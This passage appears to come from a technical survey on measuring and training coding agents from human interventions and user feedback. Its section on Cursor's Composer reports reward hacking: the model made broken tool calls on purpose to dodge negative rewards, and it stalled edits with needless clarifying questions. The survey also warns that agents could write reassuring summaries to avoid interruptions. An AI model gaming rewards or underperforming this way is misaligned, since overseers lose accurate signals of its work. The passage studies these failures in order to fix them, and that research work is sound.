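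Baumann and colleagues also give some evidence of faults that users don't react to. In the 41% of sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the code that the user kept, users interrupted and pushed back about as often as in other sessions. But an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of this code, compared with 0.15 where the user and the agent wrote the code together and 0.12 where the user wrote it alone. One of the scanner's rules, about build settings, produced a third of the findings, so the gap may partly reflect the kinds of file that agents write. Still, a rate based on users' objections would not have shown the gap.

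Anthropic finds that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, but in *SWE-chat* the agent asks in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt. The two data sets cover different users and may also define clarification requests differently. *SWE-chat* appears to count only uses of a special question tool, which would miss a question typed at the end of an ordinary reply.

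### The same simulated user for every agent

A comparison of agents by how much correction they need should keep the users and tasks the same. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *SWE-Together* by replaying real sessions with a simulated user. They started from 11,260 recorded sessions, including those in *SWE-chat*, and turned 109 into tasks that an agent can attempt in a restored copy of the project.

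1. The agent gets the original user's first request.
2. After each turn, a language model playing the user reads a summary of what the agent did. It knows what the original user wanted and what prompted each of their later messages.
3. It either sends a message or stays silent. It is supposed to speak only if the agent's work calls for it, so an agent that gets something right the first time doesn't hear the original complaint.
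4. At the end, a separate model scores the code against a list of goals that is the same for every agent. A run passes if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1.

The count of corrections is

$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}},$$

where a correction states that the work is wrong or incomplete, and a nudge only hints at it. New requests and neutral questions don't count, which removes one of the problems with pushback rates. The table shows the results for seven models, two runs per task, with a last column calculated from the published averages.

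| Model | Runs passed | User Correction per task | Minutes per task | User Correction per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 | 23.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 | 23.2 | 4.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 | 24.5 | 3.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 | 38.8 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 | 36.2 | 3.6 |

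Models that needed more correction tended to pass fewer runs, with a correlation of −0.92 between User Correction and the share of runs passed. But there are only seven models, and much of the correlation comes from those at the top and bottom of the ranking. Without MiniMax-2.7 it is −0.81. The models ranked second to fifth needed nearly the same amount of correction, and the two better ones needed slightly more. The count can distinguish a strong agent from a weak one, but not two similar agents.

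The relationship also depends on counting corrections per task. Per hour, the best and worst models have equal correction rates because MiniMax-2.7's corrections are spread over a longer run, and GPT-5.5 looks worst because it is fast.

The pass rates in the table are intervention-aided success rates, since the simulated user supplies missing requirements and points out mistakes during the task. Nobody ran the same tasks without the user, so it isn't clear how much each model depends on the help.

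Four people tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. They mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulated user can't interrupt during a turn or edit the code itself, so *SWE-Together* measures something like pushback, not interruptions.

### When software corrects the agent

Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta (*Wink*, 2026) measured misbehaviour directly instead of waiting for users to react. They read hundreds of agent runs that users had marked with a "Dislike", listed the common faults, and had a language model look for them in 42,920 ordinary runs. It found at least one fault in 29.2% of the runs. In 16% of runs the agent didn't follow instructions, in 14% it kept failing to use a tool correctly, in 6.6% it made changes nobody had asked for, and in 5.2% it got stuck in a loop. A run could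 have several faults. This measure doesn't depend on how attentive the user is, but it can find only the faults on the list.

Their system, Wink, uses the same kind of detector while the agent is working. Every few steps a second model reads the record so far, and if it finds a fault, it inserts advice that the user doesn't see. In a 15-day test, Wink ran on half of the live traffic, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session there than in the other half.

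This is the best-controlled count of human interventions in this section, because random assignment should have given both groups similar users, habits and tasks. The effect is small compared with Wink's other headline figure, a 91% recovery rate for runs in which it stepped in once. But that figure has no comparison group, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents had recovered by themselves before the advice arrived. In a separate trial that compared advice with silent detection, the detector found faults in 15.1% of its checks with advice and 18.6% without.

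As with *UniIntervene*'s automated helper, fewer human interventions don't mean that the agent itself improved. The test also reports tool failures, running time and computing costs, but not whether the tasks succeeded. Good advice can also increase the number of human interventions. When an agent had drifted from its instructions, Wink sometimes led it to stop and check with the user, which was right but added a user turn.

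### Matching robot events to agent events

Most of the robot events have a rough equivalent:

| Robot event | Agent event | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover: the supervisor takes the controls | The user interrupts a turn or, with a web agent, starts clicking on the page | The moment, and the agent's last action |
| Request for help: the robot calls the supervisor | The agent stops to ask a question, offer a choice or get permission | The question, and whether the agent could have gone on without an answer |
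| Correction: the supervisor steers | The user types what to do instead, or edits the files | The message or edit, and the earlier action it refers to |
| Hand-back: the policy gets control again | The user sends the next prompt or presses "resume" | Whether the agent did any more work |
| No takeover: the supervisor lets the robot go on | The turn ends without an interruption | Whether anyone was watching |

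The match is closest for agents that operate a web browser, because the person can use the same page. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people do 20 tasks each with such an agent and defined an intervention just as roboticists do. On the ten tasks that everybody did, the human took 1.6 of 8.7 steps on average, a human share of 18%. (Their own "intensity" measure divides human steps by agent steps instead, which gives a higher figure for the same data.)

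They also measured how often people handed control back, and found four styles of supervision. Some people hardly ever stepped in. Some stepped in briefly and early, then handed back. Others intervened often and alternated with the agent, and the rest stepped in late and finished the task themselves. People in the last group intervened rarely, but when they did, it usually meant the agent didn't finish the task, so the log also has to record whether the person handed control back.

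People also intervened because the agent had chosen something they didn't want but hadn't ruled out, such as a brand of toothpaste. Interventions for this reason are rare when a robot is inserting a peg.

### Where the match fails

HG-DAgger's supervisor watches the whole time, but users of language-model agents rarely do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, and that a growing number of them ran four or more agents at once. Nobody can watch four agents closely while doing other work. A supervisor who lets a robot keep driving is probably content with its driving, but a user who doesn't interrupt an agent may not be watching it.

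Because users aren't watching, they notice mistakes late. Sirius can attribute a takeover to the 15 steps before it, but a language-model agent may choose the wrong database in its third action, build on that choice for forty more, and get its first complaint the next morning. The timing of the complaint gives almost no clue about which action was wrong, and the complaint may not appear in that session's log at all.

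Users of language-model agents mostly type instructions instead of taking control. Typed instructions don't count as human actions, so the human share of steps is zero even in a session where the user had to explain everything five times. It is also unclear where an intervention ends, since ten prompts about the same bug could count as one intervention or ten. The agent still has to carry out the correction, so a clumsy agent can turn one clear instruction into several. A robot's supervisor fixes the problem directly, so the length of the intervention mostly reflects the problem and the supervisor's skill.

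Finally, users can approve actions in advance, so their permission settings help determine when a person steps in. People also tend to oversee the most complex work least. Anthropic sampled uses of its models in other companies' software and estimates that a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line, but in only 67% on the most complex. A low intervention rate on complex tasks may therefore partly reflect that nobody was asked for approval.

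### A procedure for measuring agents

Because of these differences, the following procedure separately measures stops initiated by users, stops initiated by the agent, and the agent's success without help.

1. **Test the agent alone first.** Run it on tasks it hasn't seen, with a full description and nobody to answer. If it asks a question, an automatic reply tells it to use its judgement, and the log records the question. The result is the autonomous success rate, which may be far below the aided one. OpenAI found interventions in over half of its agents' successful tasks of 4–8 hours (the time a person would need). If 60% of such tasks succeeded, to take an invented figure, fewer than 30% did so without any intervention.

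2. **Judge the result, not the agent's report.** *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each task and found that they could return the same wrong fix every time. Whether the agent submits a fix doesn't show whether the fix works, and neither does getting the same answer twice. The grader needs checking too. Wu and colleagues scored the code from the original sessions, and only 73 of 93 solutions passed, partly because the goals included things that code can't contain, such as an explanation to the user.

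3. **Add tasks where the agent ought to ask.** Leave out something it can't guess, such as which of two customer lists to delete. An agent that guesses right here has been lucky. For these tasks, report how often the agent asks, and for the fully described ones, how often it goes ahead without asking. These are the sensitivity and specificity that Luijkx and colleagues used for robots.

4. **In real use, record who ended each turn.** Either the agent finished, the agent stopped to ask, the user interrupted, or something crashed. Report user-started and agent-started stops separately, per 100 turns and per completed task, and include abandoned sessions. Automated corrections like Wink's need their own line.

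5. **Record late objections.** These are pushback, undone changes, and later repairs to the agent's work. Where possible, link each one to the action that caused it. Otherwise, users who only check at the end will make the agent look better than users who watch.

6. **Give each stop a reason.** The user's might be an error, missing information, slowness or a change of mind, and the agent's might be an unclear request, missing access or a need for permission. Have people check a sample of the labels if a model assigns them.

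7. **Compare like with like.** Group the results by permission setting, the user's experience, the kind of task and the number of agents running at once. If possible, assign versions of the agent to users at random, as Nanda and colleagues did. A developer who also trains on any of these signals needs the additional checks that apply to a robot's intervention count.

Suppose the procedure gives these invented results for two versions of an agent, with the same users and settings:

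| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User interruptions per 100 turns | 9 | 4 |
| Agent questions per 100 turns | 3 | 10 |
| Late objections per 100 turns | 40 | 40 |
| Success alone, fully described tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Asks when information is missing | 30% | 80% |
| Goes ahead when nothing is missing | 95% | 93% |

Version 2 is no better at the work, but it asks far more often when it should and hardly more often when it shouldn't, so users have less reason to stop it midway. Neither the first row alone nor the sum of the first two rows describes this change well. By the first row, version 2 needs less than half as much human intervention, and by the sum it needs slightly more, 14 stops per 100 turns instead of 12.

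## Training language-model agents on interventions

Developers can also train an agent on the records that show how often people step in. Robot developers use such records to teach the robot to copy the person's corrections and to call for help at the right time, and to penalise whatever made the person take over. Developers have tried all three methods on language-model agents, mostly for coding. An agent may take a hundred actions on one task, and few people would read them all, so a second model often supervises instead.

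### A stronger model as the teacher

A cheap way to train a small coding agent is behavioural cloning with a strong model as the expert. The strong model, the *teacher*, works through a set of tasks, and developers train the small model, the *student*, to reproduce its runs. The student has the same problem as the cloned car. If it edits the wrong file in its third turn, it gets error messages that the teacher never caused, and its training data doesn't show how to respond to them.

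Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, use DAgger to fix this. Their tasks are real bug reports from open-source projects, with automated tests that check the fix. A turn here is one action by the agent, such as running a command or editing a file. Training has five rounds of 512 runs, and in each round:

1. At every turn, a weighted coin toss decides whether the teacher or the student acts.
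2. Whoever acts, the teacher also writes down what it would do at that point.
3. The researchers drop runs that end without a valid submission, and train the student to reproduce the teacher's answers in the rest.

The probability that the teacher acts in round $i$ is

$$\beta_i = \max\big(0.6,\; 1 - 0.2\,(i-1)\big),$$

so the teacher takes every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% after that.

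Human experts struggled with DAgger because they had to label a run they weren't controlling, and because sharing control with the student made the controls feel laggy. Neither problem should matter much for a language model acting as the expert, since it takes the whole history as input at every turn and can label the student's run as easily as its own.

The table shows what share of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug reports, each student solved. The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion.

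| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In *on-policy distillation*, the student works alone, and training moves the probabilities it gives to each word towards the teacher's. DAgger's lead over it is 18 tasks for the smaller student and 17 for the larger, which could be chance in either case. The larger student's lead over cloning is 30 tasks, which is harder to put down to luck. (The reinforcement-learning baseline trained on only 293 tasks, so its poor result says little.)

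To check whether DAgger was fixing the intended problem, Li and colleagues also let the 4B students work alone on 100 tasks and measured how far their word probabilities were from the teacher's. With cloning, the distance fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Further cloning apparently made the student better at imitating the teacher's runs but worse at dealing with its own.

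The student still had little experience of working alone. When the teacher takes 60% of turns at random, the chance that the student takes any given ten turns in a row is about 1 in 10,000. The variant in which the student starts and the teacher finishes gives the student up to 40 turns in a row, but it did slightly worse. It's unclear whether long stretches of poor work make bad training data or the difference is noise.

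### Steps that can't be judged alone

DAgger assumes that the teacher knows the right action at every step. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, argue that this assumption holds for robots but not for language-model agents, for two reasons.

Many of a language-model agent's steps can be judged right or wrong only later. A person can see that a gripper is about to miss a peg, but looking for a bug in the payment code may be sensible until the tests show that the bug was in the date handling.

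The second is that DAgger copies the teacher's mistakes. The coding experiment gives some support to this. Li and colleagues had the teacher attempt each of the 2,338 training tasks once, and only 684 attempts (29%) passed the tests. The cloned student learned from those successes, while the DAgger student learned from the teacher's advice on every run that ended in a valid submission, whether or not the fix worked.

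The alternative proposed by Lyu and colleagues, called SCoRe, waits until the run is over:

1. The student learns the basics by cloning some of the teacher's runs.
2. It attempts a new task alone, to the end.
3. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the whole run, finds the earliest mistake and rewrites only that step.
4. The student carries on from there. If it goes wrong again, the teacher corrects the next mistake, up to five times.
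5. If the student then gets the right answer, the corrected run becomes training data. Otherwise the researchers don't copy it, though they keep some of these tasks for reinforcement learning.

This resembles a supervisor who takes over for one step and then hands back control, except that the takeover happens later, in a replay. Most tasks needed only one correction.

In the reinforcement-learning stage that follows, the student restarts from just before its original mistake. It gets the largest reward for a correct final answer. If the answer is wrong, it gets 0.5 for reproducing the teacher's correction, or 0.1 for a well-formed step that differs from the original mistake.

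On eight sets of maths and factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.0 after cloning, 46.1 after training on corrected runs and 52.3 after reinforcement learning. Its 72-billion-parameter teacher averaged 51.1. The larger gain came from reinforcement learning, in which the student practised from the point where it had gone wrong instead of copying. This also raised its score above the teacher's, which copying alone rarely does.

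Lyu and colleagues also show that the student's expected number of extra mistakes grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. The bound is $H\epsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the chance of departing from the teacher at each step, compared with $\tfrac{1}{2}H(H-1)\epsilon$ for cloning. With 40 steps and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bounds are 2 and 39. But this analysis counts only whether each step was right, so it treats deleting the only copy of a file the same as a typing error. DAgger's original bound included the factor $u$ for mistakes that are hard to recover from, and an analysis of agents with access to real systems needs that factor too.

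The objection to DAgger is convincing for long tasks, but the SCoRe experiments used runs of at most 8 steps, while those of Li and colleagues allowed 100. SCoRe also needs a task with a checkable answer. Even then, a right answer is only indirect evidence that the correction helped, since the student might have succeeded on a second attempt without it.

### Training a gate for coding agents

Correcting an agent's past run can't undo what the agent has already done. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. Half had made their decisive mistake by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came only around step 16.

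Their system, HiSentinel, therefore judges each action before it happens. A small model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters reads the task, the history and the action that the agent proposes, and chooses one of three responses:

- **Allow:** the action goes ahead.
- **Redirect:** the system blocks the action and tells the agent what is wrong, and the agent proposes another.
- **Pause:** the agent stops until a person supplies missing information, a preference or permission.

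This is a robot gate like ThriftyDAgger's, except that the gate is a separate model and has a third option between letting the agent continue and calling a person.

The training data are 6,923 decision points from recorded coding sessions, about a third of them from the SWE-chat collection. GPT-5.5 labelled each one and could see what happened later in the session. It judged whether stepping in would make the agent more likely to finish the task than leaving it alone, so an untidy action the agent was already correcting counted as "allow". People then audited the labels and rejected a quarter of the proposed interventions. Real pauses are rare, so many examples come from moments when a coding agent had asked its user a question.

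The gate must decide before an action's outcome is known, so Zhao and colleagues train it in two stages. First, a large model learns to tell "allow" from "intervene" when given the outcome. Then the small model that serves as the gate, which is given only what is known before the action, learns from the labels and the large model's probabilities. It uses those probabilities only on examples where the large model was right and gave the right answer a higher probability with the outcome than without it. When the small model was trained without the large model, the gate's benefit on the first benchmark below fell from 14 points to 4.

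| Coding agent | 50 bug reports, alone | With HiSentinel | 100 tasks with missing details, alone | With HiSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

These figures are for the larger gate. The improvement is consistent, but the samples are small. In the 50-task test with Qwen3-Coder, the gate rescued eight tasks and spoiled one. If it made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. In another run, the researchers reused stored computations to save time. This should have barely changed the gate's decisions, but the score dropped from 22 tasks to 18. So a difference of a few tasks seems to be noise, and the true gain could be well below 14 points. The gate also increased token use by about half.

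Qwen3-Coder was also the teacher for Li and colleagues' student models. It solved 30% of these tasks on its own, and the 8B student solved 29.8% of the larger set with different software around it. If the two figures are comparable, training the student further to imitate its teacher would have gained little.

In one case, the agent was trying to stop a documentation tool from warning about pages that did exist. It proposed an edit that added an empty branch to the code and left the warning in place. HiSentinel blocked the edit with a request for a more focused fix, and the agent's next version passed all the tests. The agent failed the same task without HiSentinel.

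Judged on what was known at the time, the timing of the gate's 242 interventions was helpful in 109 cases, neutral in 106 and harmful in 27. By contrast, a method that gave the agent feedback after every fifth step intervened 284 times, helped three times and made the agent fail six tasks it would otherwise have solved.

Missed interventions seem to matter more than false alarms, because an agent can often see that a warning is wrong and carry on, but nothing stops a mistake that was missed. This is a reason to set the threshold for stepping in fairly low when it only means sending the agent a message, but not when it means calling a person away from other work.

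The gate was much weaker on failed runs from another data set, where it picked out the exact decisive step in about 10% of runs and came within one step in about 16%. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are limited, because a log records only what followed the action the agent took. Whether an intervention would have helped remains a matter of judgement.

### Users' reactions as a reward

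In both of these approaches, a model decides what counts as a mistake. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, leaves more of that to its users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains Composer, its coding model, on how people react to it:

1. The current version of the model serves real users, and the editor records what they do with its work.
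2. Software turns these reactions into rewards.
3. The company updates the model on billions of tokens of such interactions.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, and if it hasn't become noticeably worse, it replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. The speed matters because it means the feedback is about the model being trained, or one almost identical to it. If the data came from an older version, training might keep reinforcing a behaviour after it had stopped being useful.

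In A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a model, the newly trained model's code edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The model responded 10.3% faster. These are the company's own figures, reported without sample sizes or baselines. If they are relative changes and, for example, 20% of follow-up messages had been dissatisfied, the new rate would be about 19.4%. That improvement could be worthwhile across millions of conversations, but most users wouldn't notice it.

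The argument for real users is that they are hard to imitate. Jackson and colleagues note that simulating the computer an agent works on is much easier than simulating the person directing the agent, and that errors in the simulated user carry over into training. Simulated users are improving. Baumann and colleagues suggest training them on recorded sessions, and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds them from such sessions so that other agents can attempt the same work. But *SWE-WhatIf* finds that models rank differently depending on how users steer them, so an agent trained with one kind of simulated user may learn to suit that kind.

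### How Composer gamed the reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

In the first, the training software discarded any example in which the model had called a tool, such as a file reader, incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail the task, because discarded examples never brought a negative reward. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

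In the second case, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. The company wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage the model from editing less and less, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a change. The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

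Both tricks exploit an outcome that carries no penalty. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question or a discarded example earns 0. An edit with a 90% chance of being kept earns $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on average, so the model makes it. An edit with a 40% chance earns $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so the model gets a higher reward by asking a question or breaking a tool call. It ends up attempting only easy tasks. A robot can avoid RLIF's penalty in the same way by sitting still.

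The second trick could also have lowered the interruption rate while the agent did less of the work.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues say that real-time training gives a model more to exploit, because every part of the software that turns users' reactions into rewards can have a flaw. But they also claim that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it simply earns the model a higher score, because real users have work to finish and complain when the model cheats.

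This seems right for some kinds of cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training a later model on artificial tasks that required it to rebuild a feature deleted from a project. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. The first trick works only because the deleted function left a trace, and there would be no such trace when a real user asks for a new feature.

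But users can penalise only what they notice. The company found the needless questions by watching the editing rate, and it does not attribute the discovery to users' complaints. The claim also depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves and that neither of their cases met.

An edit with a hidden flaw stays in the project just as a good one does, so it earns the same reward. A robot that seats parts badly out of its supervisor's sight poses the same problem. The problem is worse when a flaw takes time to appear. Composer currently gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, so that feedback would miss a flaw that appears a week later, and by then the information could be more than 30 versions out of date.

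Rewards based on edits also miss much ordinary use. Baumann and colleagues found that people most often want a coding agent to help them understand existing code, which produces no edit to keep or discard.

Real users probably make it harder for a model to cheat in ways they can notice while the system is waiting for their reaction. Developers still need tests and reviewers to catch cheating that users can't see or notice too late.

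### Learning from old conversations

Most developers don't retrain their agents every few hours. *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the use of user feedback in coding agents as "still largely passive and offline", meaning that developers extract it from old logs for a later round of training.

The paper does this itself, with 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant. A language model read each user reply and labelled it as positive, neutral or negative about the work just done. It also recorded whether each complaint was fair, so that a correct answer didn't automatically count as a mistake when an engineer rejected it. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, and satisfied users mostly just moved on to the next request.

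Clear praise is thus rare, and most of the usable signal is complaint. The simplest way to use it is to copy all the agent's responses but give less weight to those that drew complaints, as Sirius does with the robot's last steps before a takeover. The results, averaged over three sets of bug-fixing tasks, were uneven:

| Weight on responses that drew complaints | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (same as neutral responses) | 41.8% |
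| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (left out) | 37.2% |

Leaving out the criticised responses made the agent worse, whereas Sirius did well when it gave zero weight to the 15 steps just before a takeover. The results probably differ because of how much each method discards. The steps Sirius drops are likely to contain the mistake, but a complaint about the language-model agent covers everything it did in response to one request, which may be dozens of sound steps and one bad one.

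The Qwen team's preferred method, *Span-KTO*, tries to push the model away from criticised responses as well as teaching it less from them. For each response $S$ that drew praise or complaint, it computes

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \big[\ln \pi_\theta(y_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. (Each probability also depends on the text so far.) A positive $r(S)$ means that training has made the response more likely. The loss raises $r(S)$ for praised responses and lowers it for criticised ones, both relative to a running average, and the model simply copies the neutral ones.

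Span-KTO did better than plain copying on all five benchmarks. It solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 54.2% for plain copying, and 28.1% of a private set of the company's tasks, against 14.8%. These are again a company's results on its own models, but each method used the same conversations, so the gain probably comes from the complaints. On tasks it still failed, the Span-KTO model also wasted less effort and explained the problem more clearly, in grading done by a model.

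### Which action gets the blame

A complaint about a long piece of work leaves open which part was wrong. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake at tool call 12, for example by choosing the wrong database, and the user stops it just after call 30. Under RLIF's rule, call 30 gets a penalty of −1. If the critic passes this back to earlier calls with a discount $\gamma$ per step, call 12 receives $\gamma^{18}$ of it. In this one run, the calls would share the blame as follows:

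| Tool call | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, harmless | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 12, the mistake | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 13, builds on the mistake | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 29, builds on the mistake | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 30, the last before the stop | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the higher discount, call 12 looks hardly worse than call 1. With the lower one, call 12 gets a sixth as much blame as call 29, even though call 29 may have been sensible given the database already chosen. Neither discount singles out call 12 as the mistake. Sirius's rule would do no better here, because its 15-step window covers only calls 16 to 30, so training would imitate call 12 as if it were a good action.

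In robot training, repetition solves much of this problem, because the critic is trained on the same stretch of corridor with and without the mistake. Coding sessions rarely repeat, since each has its own project, request and history. A critic would have to recognise the same kind of mistake in quite different settings, which presumably takes far more data.

Putting the feedback where the mistake happened helps. In Cursor's example, an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls, so the one mistake barely changes the reward for the whole run. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint into the record at the faulty turn, such as a reminder of the available tools, and looked at how it changed the model's probabilities. Training then moved the model without the hint towards those probabilities, for that turn only. In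 effect, the model learns to act as it would have if someone had corrected it at that turn.

This works well when software can find the faulty turn, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Using the wrong database produces no error message, so somebody or something still has to read the session and find call 12. *The Verification Horizon* lists this as an open problem.

A user may interrupt an agent that has made no mistake. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents by interrupting them partway through a task with a message that changes what the user wants. The paper first lets the agent finish the original task to count the actions it takes, then replays the run and interrupts it after a fixed proportion of them. If the agent had done everything right up to that point, a penalty for the interruption would teach it to avoid good work. Training should instead target how the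 agent adapts afterwards.

### A training procedure

For a coding agent, these results suggest the following procedure. Each step has a weak point that the developer should expect to meet.

1. Start with an agent that can already do simple tasks, by training it on good runs from a stronger model or a person. Li and colleagues found that a weak student learned slowly from its own runs. At an early stage, on-policy distillation had brought it to 13% of a 100-task test and DAgger to 20%. A student that only copies will also tend to stop improving somewhere near its teacher's level.

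2. Record sessions so that someone can replay them. Besides what a log for measurement holds, this means saving the state of the project before each action. If the log keeps only sessions that led to saved code, the worst failures will be missing from the training data.

3. Separate objections to the agent's work from other stops, using the reasons in the log. Only fair objections should lead to a penalty, and a model that sorts them will get some wrong.

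4. Find the earliest bad action by reading the whole session, including how it ended. A reviewer who knows the ending may condemn a choice that was reasonable at the time, and the agent can't learn to foresee what nothing in its record suggested. It helps to ask, as Zhao and colleagues did, whether stepping in at that moment would have made success more likely.

5. Test each correction by restoring the project to that point, inserting the correction and letting the agent finish. One success after a correction is weak evidence, since the agent may succeed on some attempts anyway. To tell a 50% success rate from 70% reliably takes about 90 runs of each, so this kind of proof is affordable only for types of correction that recur. It also requires a result that tests can check.

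6. Mix the corrections with plenty of ordinary work. The robots that Fang and colleagues trained on half corrections sometimes got worse at their tasks. The Qwen team's results point to the opposite mistake as well, which is to throw away everything a user criticised.

7. If users' reactions become a reward, give every outcome a value, including broken tool calls, questions and abandoned sessions. Penalise confirmed mistakes, not the act of stopping the agent. Users learn what an agent has done largely from the agent's own messages, so a model with a penalty for every interruption could gain by writing reassuring summaries. Even a careful reward will have gaps, so the developer should track quantities that the reward doesn't include, such as edits and questions per turn, and investigate when one of them moves sharply.

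8. Before release, test the agent on unseen tasks with nobody to help it, then give it to a random share of users. Some graders' verdicts should never enter training. A team that releases a version every five hours could put more than 30 a week through the same tests, and by choosing among them it would gradually train on those tests too, so it has to replace the tasks regularly.
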